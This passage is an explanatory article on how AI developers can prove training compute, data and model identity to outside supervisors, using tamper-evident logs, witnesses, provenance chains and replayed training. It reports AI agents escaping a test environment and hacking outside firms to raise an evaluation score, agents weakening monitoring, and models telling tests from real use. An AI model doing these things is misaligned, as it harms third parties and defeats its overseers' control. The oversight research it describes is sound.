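# Technical mechanisms for attesting AI development processes to outside supervisors

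## What outside supervisors want to verify about AI development

Verifying AI development means checking, from outside a company, whether it built and released its AI models the way it says it did. The developer is the company, the supervisor is the outside body with authority over it, such as a regulator, and the verifier is the inspector, auditing firm or computer program that carries out the check. The models in question are frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day. Most of what the supervisor wants to know is factual, such as how much computation went into training, what data the developer used, which tests it ran, and whether the model customers now use is the one it tested.

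Supervisors would often rather verify what a model can do and whether it is safe than how it was developed. But according to the UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI*, a brief by independent scientists, even developers struggle to verify many properties of their own models, because the techniques for understanding a model's inner workings are still inadequate. The brief describes better prospects for checking the developer's conduct. Outsiders could establish, now or soon, how much computing power a developer has and how it is allocated, where the chips are, where the training data came from, and whether the developer followed its testing protocol. The field therefore tries to use good evidence about the developer's conduct to compensate partly for weak evidence about the model's capabilities.

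### Origins

The idea took its present shape in *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020), an April 2020 report with 59 listed authors from companies, universities and research institutes. They argued that AI companies had published plenty of ethics principles, but outsiders had no good way to tell whether the companies followed them. Air passengers, they pointed out, trust the technologies, laws and institutions that surround a manufacturer rather than its publicity about safety. For AI, they proposed using verifiable claims, which are falsifiable statements that evidence and argument can make more or less likely. This is a looser standard than the mathematical proof that computer scientists seek in "formal verification".

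Their ten recommendations covered institutions, software and hardware, and most current proposals can be traced to one of them. They called for research into third-party auditing, standards for audit trails, security features in AI chips, and a trial in which a lab would measure in great detail the computing power used for a single project. They also conceded that some important claims cannot be verified, and that governments and standards bodies would still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

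Technical designs followed over the next years, and in 2026 developers' own staff began to call for such tools in large numbers. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped a locked testing environment and hacked into at least two outside companies to get a better score on a cybersecurity evaluation, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). A statement titled "Pacing the Frontier" appeared a week later, and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI labs had signed it by the following day, according to Nolan's *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (2026). The signatories asked the US government to support an international effort to build the "technical and governance tools" for pacing automated AI development, arguing that competition presses every company and country not to slow down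 alone. The blogger thezvi reproduced most of the text in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, along with a statement from OpenAI that it hoped to contribute.

A company that slows down because its rivals have promised to do the same needs a way to verify that they have. In September, Anthropic's chief executive proposed in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that every frontier company give outside evaluators continuing, employee-like access, which he described as the key step for making any pacing commitment verifiable. The evaluators would work alongside company staff, as some bank supervisors do at banks, and would examine training pipelines as well as finished models. By November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), he wanted auditing and embedded evaluators written into legislation. Stan (2026) reported in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor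 model safety'* that the leading labs have agreed to hire external auditors under a White House accord.

### How developers make a frontier model, and what records remain

A model is a neural network, which in practice is a very large file of numbers, called weights, and the code that runs them. Developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). Developers build these systems in stages.

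In pretraining, thousands of specialised chips run for weeks or months. The software feeds the network a batch of text, code or images, measures how badly the network predicted the material, adjusts the weights slightly, and repeats this up to millions of times. This leaves a long record, which includes the dataset and the order in which the run used it, the training code, and settings such as the size of each adjustment and the random numbers used at the start. It also includes checkpoints, which are copies of the weights that developers routinely save during training. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) calls the data, code and checkpoints together a "training transcript". *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (2026) also lists software versions, the type of chip, start and end times, and a fingerprint of the finished file.

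Later training, or post-training, turns the raw network into a usable assistant or agent. The developer trains it on examples of good answers and on tasks where software rewards success, a method known as reinforcement learning. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that since January 2025, capability gains have come increasingly from post-training and from extra computation at the time of use, and less from larger models alone. This makes verification harder. A verifier who saw only the pretraining transcript could miss much of what made the model capable, and post-training can consist of many shorter runs, some of them on text that other models wrote.

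Testing leaves records of the test questions, the model's answers and the scores. A careful developer also records exactly which version was tested. Staff may then use the model internally for a while, to write code or run experiments, before its public release. This leaves usage logs and records of chip time. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposed that each company keep a single database of all the computation it uses, in which the entry for each workload can include its type, user, kind of chip, hours of chip time, model and data. Release adds the file of weights on the company's servers and logs of what customers send and receive. The developer may keep changing the model after release.

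The developer writes and stores nearly all of these records itself, mostly for engineering reasons. Without a further safeguard, it could edit or delete them.

### Process evidence and capability evidence

Evidence about AI development can concern what the developer did (process evidence) or what the model can do (capability evidence). A log that lets a verifier establish that a training run used 8 × 10^25 operations is process evidence. A result showing that the finished model can exploit 60 out of 100 unfamiliar software flaws is capability evidence. A single test can yield both, since its score is evidence of capability, and the fact that the developer ran it in May on a particular version is evidence about process.

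Capability evidence is probably the better kind to have where it is reliable. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes an "evaluation gap", in which results on tests before release do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the world. It has also become more common for models to distinguish a test from real use. Choi and colleagues add that an auditor who can only question a model learns a limited amount, since its capabilities can stay hidden. An auditor who also knows the training data can better choose which capabilities to test. For example, a model trained on many texts about writing cyber-exploits warrants thorough testing of its hacking ability.

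That does not help if the developer lied about the data. Even an honest account of the data and computation does not show what the model learned from them. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, Shavit (2023) proposes monitoring large training runs through their chips. The proposal treats total training computation as an indicator of capability, but Shavit admits that the known statistical trends could not reliably predict what a particular model would be able to do.

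### The covert adversary

Papers in this field usually call the developer the "Prover" and make some assumption about how a dishonest one behaves. Shavit assumes a "covert adversary", a term from cryptography. Such a developer may gain from breaking a rule, but will do so only if it can still appear compliant. Choi and colleagues similarly assume that the developer will lie about its data only if it believes it will very probably get away with it.

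The assumption greatly reduces the work of verification, because the verifier only has to check enough records to make cheating not worth the risk. If a fraction p of the developer's records is false and the verifier checks k of them at random, the chance of hitting at least one false record is 1 − (1 − p)^k. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of 3,200 checks, which will expose misreporting in one record per thousand about 96% of the time, however many records there are in total. If only one record in a million is false, the same number of checks will find it about 0.3% of the time. The formula also assumes that the verifier can recognise a false record on sight, which is often the hard part.

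The model does not cover a developer that expects a decisive lead from breaking the rule and does not much mind being found out afterwards, or one that can finish before anybody looks. Penalties matter here, and they depend on the supervisor. A national regulator can fine a company and order it to keep records. A foreign government checking compliance with a treaty has no such power, and the other side may have state hackers working to defeat the checks. Shavit wants a monitoring system to withstand such attacks.

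Developers also distrust verifiers, because weights, data and training methods are trade secrets, and between states they may be military secrets. Choi and colleagues simplify the problem by letting the verifier see everything and trusting it to keep the material safe. Cankaya and colleagues instead require that the verifier be unable to extract the developer's proprietary information from the monitoring device. Much of the technical difficulty in later proposals comes from trying to satisfy both sides.

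### A running example

Suppose a developer makes three claims about a model to its supervisor. The compute claim is that training took at most 10^26 operations. The data claim is that the developer trained the model on a declared dataset, which contains nothing from a banned category, such as instructions for exploiting software flaws. The identity claim is that the model is the same one that the developer tested and then deployed. Practitioners have similar claims in mind. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* gives as examples that training follows agreed code and data, and that the model in service is one that passed certain evaluations. Amodo builds verification hardware, so it has an interest in the matter.

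Some laws use thresholds such as 10^26 operations, where an operation is a single addition or multiplication. A chip that sustains 4 × 10^14 operations per second would need nearly 8,000 years to perform that many, and 20,000 such chips would need about 145 days. Hardware on that scale is hard to hide, but a developer can under-report the operations by leaving out post-training or starting the record late. Choi and colleagues mention the crudest version, in which the developer claims that training began from weights that were in fact the finished product, so that the run seems to have taken almost no computation.

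A developer's claim about its training data is partly a claim that certain material was left out, which is hard to prove. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that any practical check will almost certainly miss a false dataset that differs from the true one in only a few items. Whether that is tolerable depends on what is banned. A few pages of exploit code among trillions of words may make little difference, but for some dangerous subjects a few documents might account for all of the risk.

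The identity claim matters because a developer that modifies its model after testing may leave the supervisor with test results for a model no longer in use. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), the participants' report on a May meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes proof of which model version is running as apparently feasible with current methods. The report also describes such proof as commercially useful, since developers want protection against insiders who tamper with a model. Of the three claims, this one looks easiest to prove soon.

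### Hashes, commitments, signatures and Merkle trees

Nearly every mechanism for checking such claims relies on a few cryptographic tools. One is the hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called a hash. The same file always gives the same hash, but even the smallest change gives an unrelated one. With SHA-256, a common hash function, the hash of "hello" begins 2cf24dba and the hash of "Hello" begins 185f8db3. If the function is sound, nobody can feasibly find two files with the same hash.

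A developer can use a hash to commit to a dataset without publishing it. For example, it publishes the dataset's hash in March and gives the dataset to a verifier in June. The verifier computes the hash again, and if the two hashes differ, the dataset is not the one from March. If the content is short or guessable, an outsider could discover it by hashing plausible guesses until one matched. To prevent this, the developer adds a long random number before hashing and discloses it only to the verifier.

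A digital signature ties a statement to whoever made it. Only the signer's private key can produce the signature, and anyone can check it with the matching public key, which the signer publishes. A developer that signs its training log cannot easily disown the log later, unless it can plausibly say that somebody stole the key.

A Merkle tree is a way to commit to many records with one hash. Take a log with four entries, A, B, C and D, and write H for the hash function. The developer computes H(A), H(B), H(C) and H(D), then hashes them in pairs:

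P = H(H(A), H(B)) and Q = H(H(C), H(D))

Then it hashes P and Q together to get the root, R = H(P, Q), and publishes only R. To prove later that C was in the log, the developer hands over C, H(D) and P. The verifier hashes C, hashes the result with H(D) to get Q, hashes P with Q, and checks that the result is R. The contents of A, B and D stay private. For a million records, the proof needs only about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes with SHA-256. The tree cannot reveal an entry E that the developer never put in.

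### Four questions for every mechanism

That limitation suggests how to examine any proposal for checking the compute, data and identity claims. A supervisor should ask:

1. Has anyone altered the record since the developer made it?
2. Was the record true when the developer made it?
3. Is it complete, in the sense that it leaves out nothing the rule covers?
4. Whom must the supervisor trust in order to believe the answers?

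Hashes and signatures are good at exposing changes to a record, provided the developer published its commitment before it had a reason to change anything. They are much less useful for showing that the record was true in the first place. As *The Grand Software Supply Chain of AI Systems* (2026) points out, a checkpoint's hash authenticates the file but reveals nothing about the process that produced it. A developer that used 3 × 10^26 operations can write 8 × 10^25 in its log, hash the log and sign it, and every cryptographic check will succeed. An outsider can rebuild some ordinary software from its source code and compare hashes, but this does not work for training, because tiny variations in the hardware's arithmetic make two runs of the same recipe end in slightly different weights. A partial remedy is to have the platform that runs the training write the record instead of the developer's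 staff, though the supervisor must then trust whoever operates the platform. *AIBoMGen* (2026) presents a working prototype of this approach, so far for fairly simple models on tables and images.

Completeness is a separate problem, and perhaps the hardest. Cankaya and colleagues distinguish between checking the workloads a developer has declared and showing that it ran no others. A flawless record of one training run does not verify the compute claim if a second run took place in another building. Dean and Larsen say the basic version of their company-wide database would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, because a slowdown would give companies a strong motive to cheat. They think additional measures could reduce the error to about 6%.

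Every verification mechanism requires some trust, but mechanisms differ greatly in who or what must be trusted. In *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) sort verification into oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based approaches, which correspond roughly to trusting people, mathematics or equipment. According to *AViD Workshop 2026*, relying on chips that sign reports about the code they run means trusting the chip's designer and manufacturer, including their handling of the keys. Zero-knowledge proofs, which establish that a statement is true without disclosing anything else, don't require that trust but have historically taken many orders of magnitude more computation than the work they certify. Cankaya and colleagues try to design a monitoring device that works without both sides having to trust the same processor.

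A signed letter from the developer stating the compute, data and identity claims is a useful baseline. The signature protects the letter against later alteration, but the supervisor must still trust the developer that the claims are true and complete.

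## Tamper-evident logs and signed provenance records

A developer that signs a letter about its training run in June can delete it in July and sign a different one with June's date, and the new signature would be valid. To rule this out, the developer has to record events as they happen and give outsiders a commitment to the records before it has any reason to revise them. The result is called a tamper-evident log. It is meant to let outsiders detect edits, since nobody can physically stop a company from editing files on its own servers.

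### Hash chains

The basic technique comes from *How to Time-Stamp a Digital Document* (Haber and Stornetta, 1991), which starts from the laboratory notebook. Inventors who may later have to prove the date of an idea write in a bound book with numbered pages and leave none blank, so that anyone who inserts or removes an entry will leave traces. A computer file has no binding, so Haber and Stornetta made each entry depend mathematically on the one before it.

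In the simplest version, the log's keeper computes a hash for each record that also takes in the previous hash:

h1 = H(record 1)

h2 = H(record 2, h1)

h3 = H(record 3, h2)

Changing record 2 changes h2, which changes h3 and every later value. An outsider who wrote down h500 last month can ask for the first 500 records, recompute the chain, and see whether anybody has since altered, removed, inserted or reordered any records.

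Haber and Stornetta described a time-stamping service with many customers. A customer would send the hash of a document, and the service would return a signed certificate with a sequence number, the time, and a link to the previous customer's request. Even a corrupt service would have trouble back-dating a document, because other customers would already hold the certificates issued after the false date. The only workaround they identified was for the service to fabricate a chain of certificates so long that even the most suspicious challenger would give up checking it. They also noted that a time stamp is generally evidence only against back-dating, since a document can be much older than its stamp.

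An AI developer that keeps its own log can easily fabricate a hash chain. The chain contains no other customers' records, and an ordinary computer can recompute a million hashes in about a second. The only obstacle is a chain value that an outsider already holds, so how often the developer sends one out matters a great deal. If it does so once a month, it has up to a month to rewrite new entries without being detected.

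Some older designs assume that the machine keeping the log can be trusted at first. *Secure Audit Logs to Support Computer Forensics* (Schneier and Kelsey, 1999) describes a method that prevents an attacker who captures such a machine from reading entries made before the break-in, or from changing them unnoticed. After the break-in, the attacker controls what the machine writes. The method helps an honest developer guard against hackers and its own AI systems, but it does not protect a supervisor from a developer that is dishonest from the start. OpenAI disclosed in October 2026 that some of its AI agents had weakened its monitoring, which is a good reason to send log entries straight to a machine that the agents cannot reach.

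### Proving that a record is in the log

Hash chains are slow to check, because a verifier confirming one entry may have to work through all the entries after it. In *Improving the Efficiency and Reliability of Digital Time-Stamping*, Bayer, Haber and Stornetta (1992) replaced the chain with a Merkle tree, which reduces the work from about N steps to about log2(N). They suggested printing the root in a newspaper every day. Libraries in many places keep newspapers on microfilm, so a forger would struggle to replace all the copies.

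Suppose a developer writes one log entry about every five seconds for 60 days, which makes roughly 2^20 (1,048,576) entries, then signs and publishes the root of the log's hash tree. A regulator later asks for the entry about a restart on day 23. The developer hands over that entry and 20 hashes. The first hash covers the neighbouring entry, the second covers the neighbouring pair, the third covers four entries, and so on up to the twentieth, which covers the other half of the log (524,288 entries). Together, the hashes cover the other 1,048,575 entries.

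The regulator works up the tree as in the four-record example, using the entry's position number to tell whether each new hash goes on the left or the right. If the result matches the published root, the entry was in the log. This proof, called an inclusion proof, takes 640 bytes, and a log twice as long would need only one more hash. With a hash chain, the regulator could need up to 34 megabytes of hashes.

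Each internal node in the tree is a hash of two other hashes, so a cheat could try to pass off a pair of hashes as a record. *Certificate Transparency Version 2.0* (Laurie, Messeri and Stradling), which specifies a public log for website certificates, prevents this by requiring one byte in front of records and a different byte in front of pairs before hashing.

### Proving that the log has only grown

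An inclusion proof ties an entry to a single root, but a working log has many roots. If the developer signs one root on Monday and another on Friday, checking an entry against Friday's root doesn't show whether all of Monday's entries are still in the log. Crosby and Wallach (2009), in *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, designed a log for this situation, in which the only author is a keeper nobody trusts.

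Take the four-record log from the previous section, with records A to D and root R. By Friday the developer has added E, F and G:

T = H(H(H(E), H(F)), H(G))

Friday's root = H(R, T)

To prove that Friday's log extends Monday's, the developer sends a consistency proof, which here consists only of T. The verifier kept R from Monday, so it computes H(R, T) and compares the result with Friday's root. If the developer had secretly altered C, the left half of the tree would no longer hash to R, and the developer could not feasibly find a T that made up for the difference. The proof needs more hashes when the earlier log does not fill exactly half of the tree. In an example by Laurie and colleagues, proving that a log of seven records extends one of three takes four hashes. If the later log has n entries, the proof needs at most log2(n), rounded up, plus one hashes. For 2^20 entries, that is at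 most 21 hashes, or 672 bytes. After checking the proof, the verifier can discard the old root.

Computing power is not much of an obstacle to tamper-evident logging. Crosby and Wallach ran their prototype on 80 million events, and it logged 1,750 per second on one processor core, or 10,500 when another machine did the signing. A proof that one of those events was in the log took up 3 kilobytes, compared with 800 megabytes for a classic hash chain.

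They were more worried that auditors would not check the entries. If the log's keeper knows that nobody will audit an entry, it can change the entry without being detected. Their design needs at least one incorruptible auditor. It also requires whoever submits an entry to pass the signed root on to auditors immediately, so that the submitter and the keeper cannot later agree to rewrite the entry. For a training log, the submitter would probably be an automatic process on the training cluster that sends the signed roots directly to somebody outside the company.

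### Witnesses

A dishonest keeper can still run two logs. It could show its national regulator a log in which the training run used 8 × 10^25 operations, and show investors or a foreign government another in which the same run used 3 × 10^26. Each log only adds entries, so each passes every consistency check. Engineers call this a split view. Laurie and colleagues concede that their protocol does not prevent it, and that users therefore have to treat each log as a trusted third party.

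The two audiences would discover the trick if they compared roots, and witnesses do this for them. *Keeping Authorities “Honest or Bust” with Decentralized Witness Cosigning* (Syta, Tamas and colleagues, 2015) proposed that a group of independent parties also sign an authority's statements, so that the authority could not make one in secret. In current designs, a witness stores the latest root it has signed for each log. When the keeper presents a new root, it must include a consistency proof, and the witness signs only if the proof is correct. Under the specification *tlog cosignature*, the signature means only that this root belongs to the largest consistent version of the log that the witness has seen so far. People who rely on the log then reject any root that lacks enough witness signatures.

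The number of signatures users should demand depends on how many witnesses there are and how many might be dishonest. Suppose d of n witnesses are dishonest and users demand k signatures. A split view then needs 2k signatures, k for each version of the log. An honest witness signs only one version, but a dishonest one may sign both, so the two versions can collect at most n + d signatures. With eight witnesses and a rule of five signatures, two dishonest witnesses are enough for a split view, because 8 + 2 = 10. If users demand six signatures, it takes four dishonest witnesses. Möller, writing on the mailing list of the logging project Sigsum, works out that k must exceed two thirds of n if any k honest witnesses are to be enough to exclude a split view. Demanding more signatures also makes the log easier to halt. Under the six-signature rule, three witnesses with broken machines would block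 every new root.

Witnesses don't read a log's entries, so somebody else has to check the content. Transparency.dev's *Can I Get A Witness (Network)?* explains that a witness for a log of device software could not tell whether the software was legitimate. This arrangement is convenient for AI developers because a witness needs to see only the log's name, size and root, and learns no trade secrets beyond how fast the log is growing.

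The witnesses should be independent of one another as well as of the developer. transparency.dev reports 15 purpose-built witness devices held by custodians, but a single team is responsible for them all, and the project wants more organisations to join. The network still seems young, since both transparency.dev and *Certificate Transparency*, by the network operator IPng, list test witnesses as operating and production witnesses as still in preparation.

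### Certificate Transparency

The best evidence that public logs work comes from website certificates. When a browser connects to a bank's site, the site presents a certificate in which a company called a certification authority vouches that the site belongs to the bank. Browsers accept certificates from many authorities, so one careless or hacked authority can let attackers impersonate almost any site. In 2011, hackers broke into the Dutch authority DigiNotar and used its keys to issue hundreds of false certificates. Cloudflare's *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) describes that attack as the motivation for Certificate Transparency.

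Under this system, authorities submit certificates to public logs of the kind described above. The log's operator returns a signed timestamp as a promise to include the certificate. Many browsers now reject certificates without timestamps from at least two logs. Anyone can read the logs, so a bank can search them for certificates in its name that it never requested.

In September 2015, Google found a log entry for a google.com certificate that it had neither requested nor authorised, according to *Improved Digital Certificate Security* (Somogyi and Eijdenberg, 2015). An authority owned by the security firm Symantec had issued the certificate, which was valid for one day, during an internal test. Symantec investigated and disclosed 23 test certificates issued without the domain owners' knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) reports that Google then found several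 more in a few minutes using only the logs. Symantec looked again and found another 164 certificates, along with 2,458 for domains that had never been registered. Mozilla's *CA/Symantec Issues* dates the practice to 2009.

Symantec's internal audit had missed more than 2,600 cases, and a few minutes of checking the public logs was enough to show that the audit was inadequate. The logs were incomplete because Google's browser then required logging for only one premium class of certificate. Sleevi thought that wider logging might have exposed the problem earlier, and Google made logging compulsory for all new Symantec certificates from June 2016.

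Monitoring worked less well in a later case. Between February 2024 and August 2025, the Croatian authority Fina issued twelve certificates for 1.1.1.1, an internet address that Cloudflare uses for a public lookup service. Some sat in the public logs for more than a year before an outsider raised the alarm in *Incident Report* (Zhang, 2025). Cloudflare, which operates logs and sells a monitoring service based on them, admitted that its alerts did not cover certificates for numerical addresses, that it had too many certificates to review by hand, and that it had not switched on alerts for all its own domains. It had also misjudged two private warnings in the days before the alarm. It found no sign of abuse, but it called the detection lucky because most software that uses the lookup service does not require certificates to be logged, so Fina could have left them out of the logs.

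Two features of this system would be hard to reproduce for AI training. First, browsers reject unlogged certificates, so an authority gains little by hiding one, whereas a model works just as well if its training run was never logged. Second, domain owners know which certificates they requested and can immediately recognise a false entry, but nobody outside an AI company has comparable knowledge of how many operations a training run took. A cloud provider might know how many chips it rented out, and a data supplier would know what it sold, so supervisors could ask them to check the relevant entries.

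### What a developer would log

A useful log would cover at least the following events:

| Event | What the developer records | What it helps to check |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset is ready | Hash of every file, its source, and the filtering code | The data claim |
| Run starts | Code version, settings, random seeds, hash of the starting weights, number and type of chips | Whether the run continues an earlier one |
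| Run proceeds | Step number, data used, chip-hours so far | The compute claim |
| Checkpoint | Step number, hash of the weights, state of the training software | Whether the recorded steps lead from one checkpoint to the next |
| Restart | Cause, checkpoint used, any change to data or settings | Computation that the developer discarded |
| Test | Hash of the weights, version of the test, scores | Which model the developer tested |
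| Release or update | Hashes of the weights and standing instructions, version of the safety filters, tools available | The identity claim |
| Agent action | Agent, credential, tool used, result, any human approval | What happened in an incident |

Large training runs crash and have to be restarted. Engineers also sometimes return to an earlier checkpoint because training has gone badly, then change the data or settings and continue from there. A log that contains only the path to the final model would omit this discarded work, along with any runs the developer abandoned. It would therefore understate the computation used and leave out experiments that shaped the model.

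Most entries would contain hashes, with random numbers mixed in, rather than the material itself. This keeps the log small, but it is useful only as long as the developer keeps the hashed files. Berghoff (2020), in *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks*, estimated that a network with about 134 million weights would need up to 1 gigabyte for each stored checkpoint, or 2 if the training method keeps extra numbers for every weight. At the same precision, a trillion weights take 4 terabytes, so a thousand checkpoints of a model that size would take 4 petabytes, while their hashes would take 32 kilobytes. A supervisor therefore has to specify which files the developer must keep, and for how long.

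An AI agent is a model that carries out tasks with software tools. A hash of the model's weights is not enough to identify the agent in a log, because the same weights behave differently with different instructions and tools. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes between the model, the agent (a particular configuration with its instructions and permissions) and the running process. The paper cites figures that 45.6% of organisations run agents on shared access keys and only 21.9% give agents their own identities. With a shared key, even a perfect record of an action may not show which agent took it.

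### Provenance chains

A log puts events in order. It does not by itself connect a dataset to the model that came out of it. For that, developers can use a chain of signed statements, in which each statement names its inputs and outputs by their hashes. For the running example, the chain might look like this:

1. The data team signs a statement that dataset d came from certain sources, after filtering with certain code.
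2. The system that assembles the training software signs a statement that program c came from a certain version of the source code.
3. The training platform signs a statement that it ran program c on dataset d and produced weights w.
4. The testing team signs a statement that it tested weights w, and gives the scores.
5. The operations team signs a statement that the public service runs weights w.

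A verifier starts with the last statement and works backwards, checking each signature and that every input matches an earlier output. If the testing team's statement contains the hash of different weights, the check fails at that step, and the developer has not shown that it tested the model it released.

Software engineers already use tools of this kind, such as the open-source framework in-toto. The project owner first signs a plan that lists the steps, who may carry out each one, and how the outputs of one step must match the inputs of the next. Whoever carries out a step signs a record of the files that went in and came out. The verifier compares these records with the plan to detect skipped steps and altered files. For an AI model, the plan could require a safety test between training and release, but the developer would decide what the plan requires unless the supervisor had a say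 in it.

SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts) grades how hard it is to forge the provenance record of a software build. At the first level, the record only has to exist. At the second, a hosted platform produces and signs it. At the third, the platform must also keep the signing key away from the job it is running, so that engineers cannot have their own job sign a false record. The third level is the relevant one for AI training, because the people with a motive to misreport are often the ones who write the job. A security chip in the machine can also hold the key, which shifts some of the trust to the chip's maker.

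In model signing, which is simpler, the publisher hashes every file in a model and signs the list of hashes. A user who downloads the model can then detect a replaced or damaged file. An AI bill of materials is an inventory of a model's components, such as datasets, software libraries, base models and licences. CycloneDX and SPDX, two standard formats for software inventories, have both added fields for AI. Such an inventory is only as reliable as whoever fills it in, so AIBoMGen, the prototype mentioned in the previous section, has the training platform do it. Otsuka and colleagues similarly note that model cards, the documents many developers publish to describe their models, provide no cryptographic guarantee that the model in use is the one described.

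Atlas, a framework that Spoczynski, Melara and Szyller of Intel published in 2025, combines several of these tools. It gathers signed statements about data, software and models into one lineage, uses a transparency log to protect them against later changes, and relies on trusted hardware for evidence about the machines that did the work. The three researchers tested a prototype on two machine-learning pipelines, both far less demanding than a frontier training run.

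The most thorough record proposed so far is Berghoff's, from 2020. Berghoff, who works at Germany's federal office for information security, was concerned with attackers who slip harmful examples into training data. The proposal puts the whole recipe for a training run in one hash tree: the network's design, the training method and its settings, the random seeds, a hash of every training item, the order in which the run used the items, and the starting weights. The developer signs the root. An extended version adds checkpoints, so that a verifier can recompute selected stretches without repeating the entire run. The proposal assumes that the same recipe always gives exactly the same weights, which is not generally true on large clusters.

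### Adoption by 2026

These tools have spread furthest in ordinary software. Valsorda, a cryptography engineer, points to the checksum database for the programming language Go, in which Google logs the name, version and hash of every software module it observes. Sigstore, a free signing service for open-source projects, keeps a public log of signatures called Rekor. According to NVIDIA's *Rekor v2 Signing*, the log is meant to ensure that nobody can produce a signature and then hide it. A thief who signs a fake model in a developer's name would leave a public entry that the developer could find. Sigstore's *Rekor v2 GA* announced a redesigned log whose design includes witnessing, with an instance valid from October 2025. Sigstore has since described the new log as available in production but not yet the default for signing. The Internet Engineering Task Force is developing standards for logging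 signed statements about products of any kind, including a draft edited by Birkholz, *SCITT Architecture*.

Model signing is the most mature of these tools for AI. The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry body, released the first stable version of its signing software in 2025, and NVIDIA signs the models it publishes in its own catalogue. Signing works well when anyone can download a model's weights, because users can hash the files themselves. Customers of a closed model never receive the files, so they must trust that the company's servers checked the signature. Model signing alone therefore does not settle the identity claim for most frontier models.

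### False and missing entries

These mechanisms protect entries after the developer has made them. Crosby and Wallach say that a malicious participant can insert garbage into their log. The design only ensures that nobody can later hide or change the garbage unnoticed.

A developer could falsify the compute claim by changing only the logged step count. Suppose a run has checkpoints every 1,000 steps, and in one interval the developer performs 5,000 steps but logs 1,000. Both checkpoint hashes, the signature and every inclusion proof are still correct. Berghoff describes this attack and concludes that a verifier cannot be sure of the number of steps in an interval without recomputing it. Spot checks catch the false entry only if they include that interval. Berghoff calculates that a developer who falsifies 5 of 2,500 intervals has about a 90% chance of going undetected by a verifier who recomputes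 50.

Even a truthful log leaves much of the data claim unverified. The hashes can establish which files the developer used, but somebody still has to examine those files for banned material. Berghoff makes this point about poisoned data, and says that automatic methods for finding it were not yet reliable against sophisticated attacks.

Missing entries are worse, because there is nothing to examine. Numbering the entries and requiring one every few minutes, even when nothing has happened, would at least reveal gaps in the logs of machines that report, but not machines that the developer never declared.

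Still, a false log is riskier for the developer than a false letter. The developer has to invent thousands of detailed entries during the run, before it knows which ones a verifier will ask about, and the entries have to agree with chip-hours, electricity bills and supplier records. It cannot correct them later if an inconsistency is found. If an employee reports the fraud two years afterwards, the supervisor can compare the employee's account with a signed and dated record. This may substantially deter a developer that will cheat only if it expects to get away with it.

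### Logging duties in the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, so that companies and authorities can identify risks and monitor how the systems work in use. High-risk systems include those that screen job applicants or help to run critical infrastructure. Systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features must record at least the start and end of each use, the database consulted, the input that led to a match, and the people who verified the result. Providers (under Article 19) and organisations that use the systems (under Article 26) must keep the logs they control for at least six months.

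These duties concern systems in operation, so they would not produce a log of a training run. The articles also do not require a hash chain, a published root or an outside witness, so a company could satisfy them with ordinary files that its own administrators can edit. A company that must delete old entries under privacy law could still keep its log tamper-evident, because Crosby and Wallach's design lets it delete entries under an agreed rule and prove that it removed nothing else.

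Article 53 separately requires developers of general-purpose models to maintain technical documentation, including details of the training process, data and computation used, and to give it to the EU's AI Office on request. This requirement took effect on 2 August 2025, but developers have until 2 August 2027 to comply for models that were already on the market by then. Developers can compile this written account after the fact.

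The dates for high-risk systems have been less stable. The Act as adopted set 2 August 2026 for most of them and 2 August 2027 for AI built into products already covered by EU safety law, such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 at the latest. The change needed approval from the European Parliament and the member states, so companies should confirm the dates in the current consolidated text of the Act.

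## Checking training and deployment by replaying parts of them

A verifier can check a training log by repeating some of the training. If, according to the log, 1,000 steps of training on certain data turned one checkpoint into the next, the verifier loads the first checkpoint, trains it for 1,000 steps on that data, and compares the result with the second. Unlike hashes and signatures, replay can show that a record was true when the developer made it, at least for the parts the verifier repeats. A verifier can check a deployed model in the same way, by running the declared model on some of the customers' requests and checking whether it produces the answers they received.

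### Retraining a segment

*Proof-of-Learning* (Jia, Yaghini and colleagues, 2021) described the basic method, mainly as a way to settle disputes over who had trained a model. The developer saves a checkpoint every k steps and records the settings, the data used in each step, and hashes of that data. The verifier first checks the starting weights, which should either look like random numbers from the distribution the developer names or come with a proof of their own. Otherwise a thief could train a stolen model for a few more steps and present those as the whole run. In the paper's tests, a small image classifier failed the check for randomness after about seven steps of training.

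The verifier then retrains some segments, a segment being the stretch of training between two neighbouring checkpoints. To compare the results, the verifier treats a model's weights as the coordinates of a point, so that any two versions of the model lie some distance apart. Let W₀ be the checkpoint at the start of the segment, W₁ the one the developer reported at the end, and Ŵ the verifier's own result. Choi and colleagues use this normalised error:

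error = ‖Ŵ − W₁‖ ÷ ½(‖Ŵ − W₀‖ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖)

The numerator is the distance between the two end points, and the denominator is how far the segment moved the weights, averaged over the reported run and the replay. If the segment moved the weights by about 10 units and the verifier's replay ends 0.2 units from the reported end point, the error is about 2%. The segment passes if the error is below a tolerance, ε.

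### Rounding errors and the need for a tolerance

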